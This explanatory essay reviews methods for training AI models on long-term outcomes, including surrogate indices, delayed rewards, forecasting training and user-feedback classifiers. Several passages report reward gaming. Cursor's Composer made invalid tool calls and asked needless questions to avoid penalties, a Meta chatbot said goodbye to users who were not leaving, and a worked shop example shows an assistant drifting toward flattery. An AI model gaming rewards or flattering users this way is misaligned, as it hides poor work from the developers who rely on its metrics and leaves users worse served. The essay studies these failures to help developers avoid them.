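Athey and colleagues tested their index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside had followed participants for nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate them from the early ones, with 13,725 people at three other sites supplying the past data. In the full Riverside data, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

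| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, assuming that the early effect would last gives an estimate nearly twice the true effect, because the benefit faded. The index comes close to the true effect with six quarters of data but misses most of it with only one. This result is encouraging, but the early employment figures are also part of the nine-year average the index is meant to predict, and a programme that keeps people in work is a fairly simple case.

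Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used an index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. The index combined six months of each subscriber's payments and reading. In the first experiment, 806 people received a discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. After 18 months, the researchers compared a targeting rule learned from the index with one learned from actual revenue. The index rule earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95 per cent interval from $24 less to $5 more. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering no discounts.

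An index built from one month of data also did no better than offering no discounts. The discount lasted eight weeks, so the data ended before anyone could react to the price going back up. A short-term measure has to be taken after the treatment's harmful effects have begun.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) evaluated an index on 1,098 treatment groups from Netflix's tests of personalisation algorithms. The index used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days. It led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days about 95 per cent of the time. Always concluding "no significant effect" would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, because that share of the full results was not significant. Of the updates that would have been launched based on the index, 79 per cent had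 significant benefits over the full period, and these were 65 per cent of all updates with such benefits. None of the updates launched this way would have been significantly harmful. The 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it, which make up 22 per cent of the period, so it is easier to predict than an outcome that happens entirely later.

Practitioners from other platforms report broadly similar experience. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs, though their sizes often differ. They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the same measure they cared about in the long run. The paper mainly considers a change to a ranking algorithm, but suggests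 that changes to a chatbot's model or instructions may raise a similar problem.

The exceptions they list matter more for language models than the general rule. Short-term effects reverse more often when a change affects content quality. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking shown to a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above a comparison group's. Flattery is plausibly more like clickbait than like a new page layout, since people respond to it at once and may only later find that it didn't help them.

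The platforms' evidence has other limits. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce. Teams tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the ones that run for months are not a representative sample. Most of the long-run outcomes here are activity or revenue, and correctly predicting whether people will still be using a service in six months does not establish that the service did them any good.

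### Correcting for hidden causes

Companies that run many experiments can use them to separate the effect of an early measure from the effect of temperament or free time. Each past experiment assigned its versions at random, so the versions moved the early measure for reasons unrelated to the kind of person using them. If updates that raised ratings more also raised later happiness more, the ratings contain real information about the effects of updates. Statisticians call a randomised assignment used in this way an instrument. The aim is a function $h$ whose average prediction matches the average outcome in every past version $a$:

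$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y - h(S) \mid A = a\,] = 0$$

where $A$ is the version a user received.

A direct comparison across experiments is biased. By chance, one group may contain more easily pleased users, so its ratings and its later outcomes will both be high even if its update did nothing. When most updates have tiny effects, these accidents dominate, and adding more experiments of the same size doesn't remove them. Bibaut and colleagues in 2023 solved this by splitting each group at random. They take the early measure from one half and the outcome from the other, so an accident in one half doesn't appear in both. For a single early measure, centred on zero, the estimated effect on the outcome is

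$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_a \bar S_{a,0}\,\bar Y_{a,1}}{\sum_a \bar S_{a,0}\,\bar S_{a,1}}$$

where $\bar S_{a,0}$ is the average early measure in one half of group $a$, and $\bar S_{a,1}$ and $\bar Y_{a,1}$ are averages in the other half.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends this to flexible prediction models. It assumes that the same function links early measures to outcomes in every past experiment and in the new one. This holds, for example, when the hidden cause only adds to the outcome. If the hidden cause is being easily pleased, it may make someone happier with a coat, but it must not change how much good advice helps them.

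Past experiments also have to resemble the new one. If every earlier update raised ratings by giving better advice, those experiments are little help in predicting the effects of an update that raises them by flattery. Workshop participants still preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary past data. Few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn an index this way, which takes at least as many experiments as the index has early measures. But even a handful can show whether an existing index works. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) adapts a method from clinical research to check, across many trials, how well effects on an index track effects on the real outcome.

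Where there are no past experiments, researchers can use other variables that reflect the hidden cause. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses two sets of these variables, called proxies. For job training, where the hidden cause might be ability or motivation, one set could be test scores from before the programme and the other a later survey of how confident people feel about finding work. The test scores must not affect, or be affected by, the training or early employment, and the survey answers must not themselves influence long-term earnings. For the shop, the proxies might be the ratings a user gave before the test and the same user's opinion of the shop's website, both of which partly reflect how easily pleased the user is. In a test on Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the experimental results in set-ups where the ordinary index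 was biased.

Their method still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures. They explain that a direct effect can't be identified when no dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome. If flattery leads people to buy unsuitable coats and the early measures don't capture this, knowing the buyers' temperament won't reveal the problem.

Permanent updates cause a further difficulty, because the usual index estimates the later effect of something that has stopped, such as a training course or an eight-week discount. A new assistant keeps talking to customers after the test ends. This matters less when the outcome is a single purchase than when it is whether a customer still trusts the assistant after a year of using it. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem by predicting one period at a time,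 using each period's measures to forecast the next. In two WeChat experiments with over a million users each, this reduced bias by 59.8 per cent compared with two simple forecasting methods. The method assumes that the measures in a middle period capture all the later effects of earlier exposure.

### Why training is harder than evaluation

Yang and colleagues prove that, if the three assumptions hold, the rule that is best according to the index is also best for the real outcome. They also show that choosing actions requires less than estimating effects, because the index only has to rank each pair of actions correctly for each kind of person. For example, it can overestimate the benefit of a discount as long as it doesn't rank the discount above no discount for people on whom the discount loses money.

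A single discount requires only one correct comparison for each kind of subscriber, but a language model can write an enormous number of replies to the same question, and training favours those that score highest. If even a few types of reply raise ratings without helping the user, training will tend to produce them. When the objective includes a penalty for drift, ranking replies correctly is not quite enough, because the size of each difference in reward determines how far the model moves.

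The shop's numbers show how an index that fits the past data well can fail this way. Suppose that only 1 per cent of the old assistant's replies are flattering. Ordinary replies satisfy 50 per cent of users and leave 50 per cent glad later, while flattering ones satisfy 70 per cent and leave 44 per cent glad. In the past data, about 69.7 per cent of satisfied users are glad, so the 70 per cent in the index looks correct. The developer now uses the index as the reward, which gives ordinary replies 0.50 and flattering ones 0.58. The formula for the optimal policy, with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty for drift, gives these results:

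| Penalty $\beta$ | Flattering replies | Glad users predicted by the index | Users actually glad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.02 | 36% | 52.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 57.7% | 44.2% |

The index had a small error on a rare kind of reply, and training made such replies common. Surrogacy fails because satisfied users of the new version are less likely to be glad than satisfied users of the old one. Comparability fails because the past data come from a model that rarely flattered users. A weaker penalty makes both failures worse, but it also lets the model gain more from any accurate reward.

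Human designers can cause the same problem. One participant in the industry workshop described "metric gaming", in which a team learns that people who are active after seven days are often still active after sixty, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on the seventh day rises, but the reason it predicted activity on the sixtieth no longer holds. In Yang and colleagues' setting, perhaps only devoted subscribers used to read certain sections of the newspaper. An offer that leads casual readers to those sections would raise their index scores as if they were devoted subscribers.

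Picking the update with the highest score also exaggerates its benefit, even when no model has been trained to exploit the index. If 100 updates are equally good, and the index scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring one will look about five points better than it is. An index can therefore be unbiased for an update chosen in advance and still overestimate one chosen for its high score. The Netflix results are reassuring about using an index to evaluate updates, but that index was computed on data from existing tests, and no model had been trained to raise it.

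The same risk applies to reward models built on user signals. Refitting the index to newer outcomes may correct its average prediction but still leave the replies ranked in the wrong order. After the flattering update takes over, 50 per cent of satisfied users and 30 per cent of dissatisfied users are glad, so the refitted index would add 20 points for a thumbs-up instead of 40. It would still give a flattering reply 0.44 and an ordinary one 0.40. As long as satisfied users are more likely to be glad than dissatisfied ones, any index based on thumbs alone will rank the reply that gets more thumbs-ups higher. To reverse the ranking, the shop needs either another early measure that separates flattery from good advice or real thirty-day outcomes for both kinds of reply.

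## Waiting for the outcome and training on it

When no early measure can safely replace the real outcome, a developer can wait for that outcome and use it as the reward. The invented shop would first store each conversation, along with the version of the assistant that took part and the probability that version gave to each token it wrote. After thirty days, the shop would match each customer's follow-up answer to the stored conversation and turn the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. It would then use the rewards to update the current assistant.

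The record includes the probabilities because the assistant will have changed during the wait, and the update has to correct for that change. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) explains that this correction becomes ambiguous if the training system no longer has the version of the assistant it needs for the comparison.

### A daily loop for forecasts

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs this loop every day on forecasts of real events. It gathers upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day will be 84–85°F. A language model filters out unsuitable questions, leaving about 2,000 a day, and the system keeps 500 that cover a balanced range of subjects.

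At 20:00 the model in training searches the web and gives a probability that each event will happen. It makes four separate attempts at each question, and the system stores them all. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened, adds a reward to each stored attempt and updates the model. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast:

$$r = -(p - z)^2$$

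Here $p$ is the forecast probability, and $z$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An answer without a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward. Exaggerated confidence lowers the average reward. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 gets an average reward of −0.21, and a forecast of 1 gets −0.30.

Han and colleagues trained three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight consecutive days. They saved a version after each day and tested all nine versions of each model, including the untrained one, on the same 500 questions on the same day, so later versions couldn't look better just because their questions were easier. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while Brier scores and calibration error fell. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. If events forecast at 80 per cent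 happen 60 per cent of the time, the error for that group is 20 points. All three models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones.

This is good evidence that the loop works when the delay is a day, but it is less clear what the models learned. Their search tool could reach prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices reflect the crowd's forecast. Some of the improvement may have come from getting better at finding and copying those prices, a question Han and colleagues leave to future work.

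The system also discards any question for which it can't find an answer at the scheduled time, and doesn't check again. Over five days of observation, it lost 35.65 per cent of questions this way, because a source published late or an event was postponed or cancelled. Longer delays could make the loss worse, which is one reason to use methods that correct for labels that haven't arrived yet.

### Events that have already happened

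A developer can avoid the wait by asking the model to forecast past events. The model sees only information from before a chosen date and forecasts an event that happened after that date. If the event is also too recent to appear in the model's pretraining data, the model has to forecast the outcome because it can't recall it. The developer already knows the outcome, so the reward is available immediately.

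Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and about 100,000 software-generated questions. For each question, the model received news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 5,120 generated questions. They tested it on 500 later questions of the same type and 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site.

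| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | 14B model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 293 from Metaculus | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
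| | Qwen3-235B, untrained on forecasts | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| 500 generated | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained on forecasts | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Lower scores are better in both columns, and always answering 50 per cent would give a Brier score of 0.25. Qwen3-32B was hardly better than that before training, but afterwards it beat a model seven times its size. The 14B model beat o1, but the market was still much more accurate than either. In simulated trading, the 14B model's bets made a profit of $52 on a cost of $433, nearly all of it on questions where the market's forecast was uncertain. Most of the researchers behind both studies work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates this kind of training data, so the independent results from FutureWorld are useful support.

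The way an update converts scores into advantages can undo the good incentives of the Brier score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance, and the model makes two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. The forecast of 1 scores 0.01 more if the event happens and 0.19 less if it doesn't, so its average score is lower. But after division by the standard deviation, the better of two forecasts always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap. The forecast of 1 then gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 only once, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

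The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues found this problem in practice. With standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9 per cent, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers added penalties for nonsense, stray foreign text and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

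### Leaked answers

The shortcut fails if the answer leaks into the model's input, because the model is then rewarded for finding the answer and learns little about forecasting. A misdated article can cause such a leak. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to flag test questions whose headlines contained information from after the forecast date, then removed those questions.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose that in March a developer collects questions that have already resolved, including one about whether a minister will resign by December. That question can have resolved by March only if the minister has resigned, so every question of this type in the collection has the answer "yes". Turtel and colleagues therefore kept a question in the test set only if it was due to close by the time they built the set. They also made sure that every test forecast was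 dated after the last training question had resolved.

Training on the same questions more than once is another risk. The 2025 study went through its questions once, in date order, because a second pass led to severe overfitting. By the second pass, the model had already learned from later outcomes, which could help it answer earlier questions. FutureWorld avoids all these leaks because the answers to its questions aren't known yet, but it has to wait for them.

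### Why forecasts are easier than advice

A model's prediction does not change the result of an election. That is why Turtel and colleagues (2026) could use outcomes independent of their model, and why FutureWorld could score four different forecasts against one event and could have scored many more in the same way.

Advice changes what happens next. Suppose that last winter the old assistant told a customer that a thin coat would be warm enough, and the customer bought it and was unhappy. The new assistant would recommend a thicker coat, but the shop can't tell from its records whether the customer would have liked it, because they never bought it. The shop also can't send four replies to the same customer and compare the results a month later, so it has to compare the customer's outcome with those of other people, who had different needs. Those differences add noise that forecasting avoids.

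Some advice includes a forecast. If a customer asks whether a television will be cheaper next month, the shop can train its assistant on past prices with the later ones hidden, as long as the assistant's advice doesn't affect the price. For events much further away, developers may be able to use chains of short forecasts. But learning to forecast prices accurately doesn't teach an assistant which television suits a small room.

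### What waiting costs

If the shop waits thirty days before each update, 50 updates take 1,500 days, or about four years. It can overlap the waits by continuing to collect conversations and updating whenever a batch of answers arrives. The first update still comes after thirty days, but the rest follow more quickly.

| Time between updates | Time to complete 50 updates | Updates made since the assistant wrote the replies |
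|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,500 days | 0 |
| 7 days | 373 days | 4 |
| 1 day | 79 days | 29 |

Saving this time makes the data stale. Each daily update would also use only about 290 answers, compared with 2,000 for a weekly one.

Engineers already know a good deal about stale data, because large training systems often generate responses on some computers while others update the model. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates per batch of responses from 4 to 16, and average accuracy fell with every algorithm it tested. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied how many times a model was updated before the system generating its training data received the new version. The largest learning rate (the size of each update) that kept training stable was roughly inversely proportional to that number. A smaller learning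 rate sometimes only postponed the collapse, so a long run of rising rewards did not prove that training was stable.

If the same rule held for the shop, overlapping would save much less than the table suggests. Moving from weekly to daily updates makes the data about seven times as stale, so each update would have to be about a seventh of the size, and the assistant would improve no faster. But Song and colleagues found the rule in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO without a correction for staleness. The shop could add such a correction.

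### Correcting for an older version

The standard correction is the importance ratio, the probability of a stored response under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

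Suppose the old assistant recommended coat A to 80 per cent of customers and coat B to 20 per cent, and half of A's buyers and 70 per cent of B's were happy later. In the stored records, 54 per cent of customers were happy. The new assistant recommends each coat half the time, so the shop multiplies each outcome for A by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each outcome for B by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 60 per cent, which is the share of customers who would be happy with the new assistant. The correction doesn't work for a coat that the old assistant never recommended.

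A real reply contains many tokens, and the ratio is a product with one factor for each. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the factors are independent, the variance of the ratio is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1+\chi_t^2\big) - 1$$

where $\chi_t^2$ is the variance of the factor for token $t$. When every token has the same variance, $1 + \mathrm{Var}(w)$ grows exponentially with length. A few responses then get enormous weights while the rest count for almost nothing. The effective sample size,

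$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

measures how many equally weighted responses would be about as informative. The following table assumes that each factor typically differs from 1 by 10 per cent, so that $\chi_t^2 = 0.01$, and that the shop has 2,000 answers.

| Tokens in the reply | Variance of the ratio | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1,811 |
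| 100 | 1.7 | 739 |
| 500 | 144 | 14 |

Real replies will not follow these numbers exactly, because two versions of the model usually agree almost completely on some tokens and differ more on others. But the problem does occur in long tasks. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the ratios for an agent's long sequence of actions can span several orders of magnitude.

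Many systems therefore weight each token by its own factor alone. This keeps the variance low but ignores how likely the current model was to write the text before that token. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the remaining error by a term that grows with the square of the response's length. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply only the factors up to each token. Under their assumptions, this corrects for the earlier text with less variance than the full ratio. Other systems cap or discard extreme ratios, which makes training more stable but adds some bias.

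Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed while training on mathematics problems with data up to ten updates old. The effective sample size fell first, and then the reward dropped sharply. They made updates smaller when the effective sample size was low and changed the baseline for computing advantages. Training then stayed stable on data up to 128 updates old. Smaller updates limit the damage from a batch with few useful examples, but they don't recover the lost information.

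*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives more reason to think that stale data can still be useful for training. It traces the instability mainly to updates that lower the probability of tokens that have already become unlikely under the current model. If that holds more widely, developers could suppress those updates and keep using the rest of the data.

The shop's problem may be harder than these experiments suggest. Each weekly update may contain many small training steps, so data four updates old could be dozens of steps out of date. The ratio of token probabilities also corrects only for changes in the assistant. It can't correct for the first labels of January coming from December's gift buyers, or for the shop having since changed its coat supplier.

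A developer can avoid the ratio by leaving the model's parameters unchanged and writing lessons from each outcome into a searchable memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested their company's memory product on simulated bank customers. An agent with the memory completed tasks 1.6 times as often as one without it when its only feedback was whether it had succeeded or failed. But the agent tried the same 97 tasks four times, so the memory often held lessons from earlier attempts at the same task. The developer also still has to wait for each outcome before the agent can learn from it.

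### Choosing outcomes that arrive within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, shortens the wait by choosing outcomes that arrive quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so 50 updates would take about ten days.

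The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say that progress takes large batches. They think stale data would make training harder and overoptimisation more likely. Training on this reward supplements the usual training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main reinforcement learning for a later version, which takes place in simulated coding environments.

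In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, its code edits stayed in users' projects 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3 per cent faster. An edit that stays in the project is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who finds a fault will usually change the code. But Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long an edit had to stay to count.

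Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer and fewer edits.

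Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's cheating is harder to miss when real users are trying to get work done, and that Cursor can use each attempt to find something to fix. This holds for failures that users notice within the hour, but code that works today and causes trouble next year would be rewarded without complaint, much as flattering advice is. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks in the background, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

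### Asking people later

Many outcomes don't appear in a product's records. Only the customer knows whether a mattress is comfortable, so the shop has to ask. Anderson and colleagues suggest combining questions about the particular decision with established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for evaluating a study as a whole. For a single mattress, the shop would need a question about that purchase.

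Non-response is a bigger problem in training than in an ordinary survey, because the assistant can affect who replies. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 customers are happy, and happy and unhappy customers both reply at a rate of 2 per cent. The shop gets 120 happy replies and 80 unhappy ones, a success rate of 60 per cent. If the assistant then changes its manner in a way that makes unhappy customers half as likely to reply, the measured rate rises to 75 per cent although no customer is happier. Composer's broken tool calls caused a similar problem, because there too the bad results dropped out of the data. FutureWorld can discard unanswered questions more safely because its models can't influence which ones get answers.

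The shop could instead recruit a smaller group of customers who agree in advance to answer. In the British trial of personal advice, about 95 per cent of participants returned after two to three weeks, so high response rates are possible among people who have joined a study. But customers who volunteer may be unusually patient or fond of the shop, and the shop would have fewer of them to learn from.

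Asking later also creates a privacy problem that instant ratings largely avoid. The shop must keep a link for thirty days to match each answer to its conversation, and it needs the full text of the conversation to train on the result. Someone who asked about a mattress may have mentioned a bad back or a divorce. The shop should ask separately for permission to send a follow-up question and permission to train a model on the conversation, because agreeing to the first doesn't imply agreeing to the second.

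Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that follow-ups are too noisy to use in training and too intrusive, since collecting them at scale may give a company a reason to monitor people more closely. They accept the difficulty, but reply that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects. They call for opt-in signals that require as little data as possible and protect privacy.

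The reply makes a convincing case for measuring later outcomes but a weaker one for training on them. Engagement is a poor target, but survey answers are still noisy and biased, and training on them would reward the assistant for making the bias worse. A developer can limit that risk by first using follow-ups only to compare versions, as Anderson and colleagues propose, and by checking whether the response rate changes between versions.

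## Predicting the outcome from early user behaviour

Only 2 per cent of the invented shop's customers answer its follow-up question, but every customer does something after talking to the assistant, such as typing another message, closing the window, buying the coat or asking to return it a week later. The shop can record this behaviour without a survey and train a model to predict it from the conversation. If the shop uses the prediction as the reward, it can score a new reply without waiting to see what the customer does.

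### From logged behaviour to a reward

The developer picks a behaviour, such as a thumbs-up or a return request within seven days. Each logged response gets the label 1 if the behaviour followed it and 0 if it didn't. A classifier, built much like a reward model, then reads the context $x$ and the response $y$ and gives a probability $p_\phi(x,y)$ that the behaviour will follow. Training minimises the average binary cross-entropy loss,

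$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,b \log p_\phi(x,y) + (1-b)\log\big(1-p_\phi(x,y)\big)\big]$$

where $b$ is the label. A prediction of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the behaviour follows and 1.61 if it doesn't. The average loss is lowest when predictions match real frequencies, so if customers return 30 per cent of the coats that a certain kind of reply recommends, the best prediction for that kind of reply is 0.3.

The score estimates how often past users behaved this way after similar responses, not the probability that the response is good or that the user will be glad of it in a month.

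A surrogate index takes early behaviour as its input, so it can't score a reply that nobody has received. For such a reply, the shop can use the classifier to predict the behaviour. If the classifier gives a new reply an 80 per cent chance of a thumbs-up, then with the earlier figures (70 per cent of customers glad after a thumbs-up, 30 per cent after a thumbs-down) the predicted chance of a glad customer is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. This combined prediction still depends on surrogacy, and it adds the classifier's errors.

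### Love reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, applied this method to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users could press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and did so for about 0.1 per cent of replies. The researchers used hearts because they were clearly positive, plentiful enough at Meta's scale and more common among users who later came back. They trained a classifier with 8 billion parameters on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation.

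They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10 per cent in this training set, so the scores don't match the chance of a heart in ordinary use. If they chose the replies without hearts at random, a score of 50 per cent corresponds to a chance of only about 0.9 per cent. The ranking of replies stays the same.

Given one reply that received a heart and one that didn't, the classifier scored the first higher about 85 per cent of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the developers had not trained any of those versions directly on the score, so the correlation is better evidence for using the classifier to compare versions than for using it as a reward.

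The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
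| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28 per cent means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95 per cent interval runs from 19 to 37 per cent, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Some users send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The extra uncertainty matters more for the gain of 9.7 per cent, whose interval starts at 0.7 per cent.

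Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 per cent. These percentages mean little because only differences between helpfulness scores matter. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if every reply scored 0.25 lower than the original, the helpfulness model would predict that raters prefer the original 56 per cent of the time.

The model with the largest weight on hearts also began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. Users often gave a heart as they left, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average reply to have one. When a user typed gibberish, the model repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said "bye". Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where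 it makes sense.

Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The classifier was poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

The evidence that hearts make users more likely to return is weak. In Meta's logs, users with a ten-percentage-point higher share of first-day replies with hearts had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in days 8 to 14, after adjustment for first-day chatbot use. Even if hearts caused all of this difference, the live test raised the share by only 0.028 percentage points, which would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02 per cent. The paper doesn't report whether users in the live test returned more often.

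### Character chats and version 12

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight versions and tested each for seven days. The tests measured engagement breadth (how regularly users were active) and engagement depth (how much active users engaged). Seven of the eight versions raised both, by up to 8.8 per cent for breadth and 19.4 per cent for depth.

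The main reward came from annotators' preferences. The team also trained classifiers to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write feedback. It kept only the classifiers for continuation and thumbs-up, which performed most consistently. In a small study, both largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better.

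Even these two were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving it to a clarifying question, so the thumbs classifier favoured long answers over questions. (Cursor's Composer instead learned to ask questions, because asking protected it from a negative reward.) Like hearts, thumbs-ups tended to come at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could do well by recognising the use without judging the reply. The classifiers also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

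The team therefore used these predictions only to help select training data. In rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to a prompt, and the best one goes into the next version's training data if its score is high enough. Selection limits how much a flawed score can change the model in one round. Suppose 1 per cent of the invented shop assistant's replies are flattering, and flattering replies always score highest. Picking the best of four raises their share to 3.9 per cent. If the next version fully imitates the selected replies, a second round raises it to 15 per cent and a third to 47 per cent. The limit therefore protects a developer who checks the model between rounds. The model that kept saying goodbye had also learned from the best of four replies, but over thousands of steps.

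Version 12 is an example of over-optimising a learned reward. Before each release, the team measured how often its reward models preferred the new version's reply to the old version's. On real users' conversations, successful versions typically won 50 to 65 per cent of these comparisons, while version 12 won 70.7 per cent. In live use, its breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05 per cent) and its depth was 2.9 per cent lower. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team later changed its data and annotation guidelines to reduce it.

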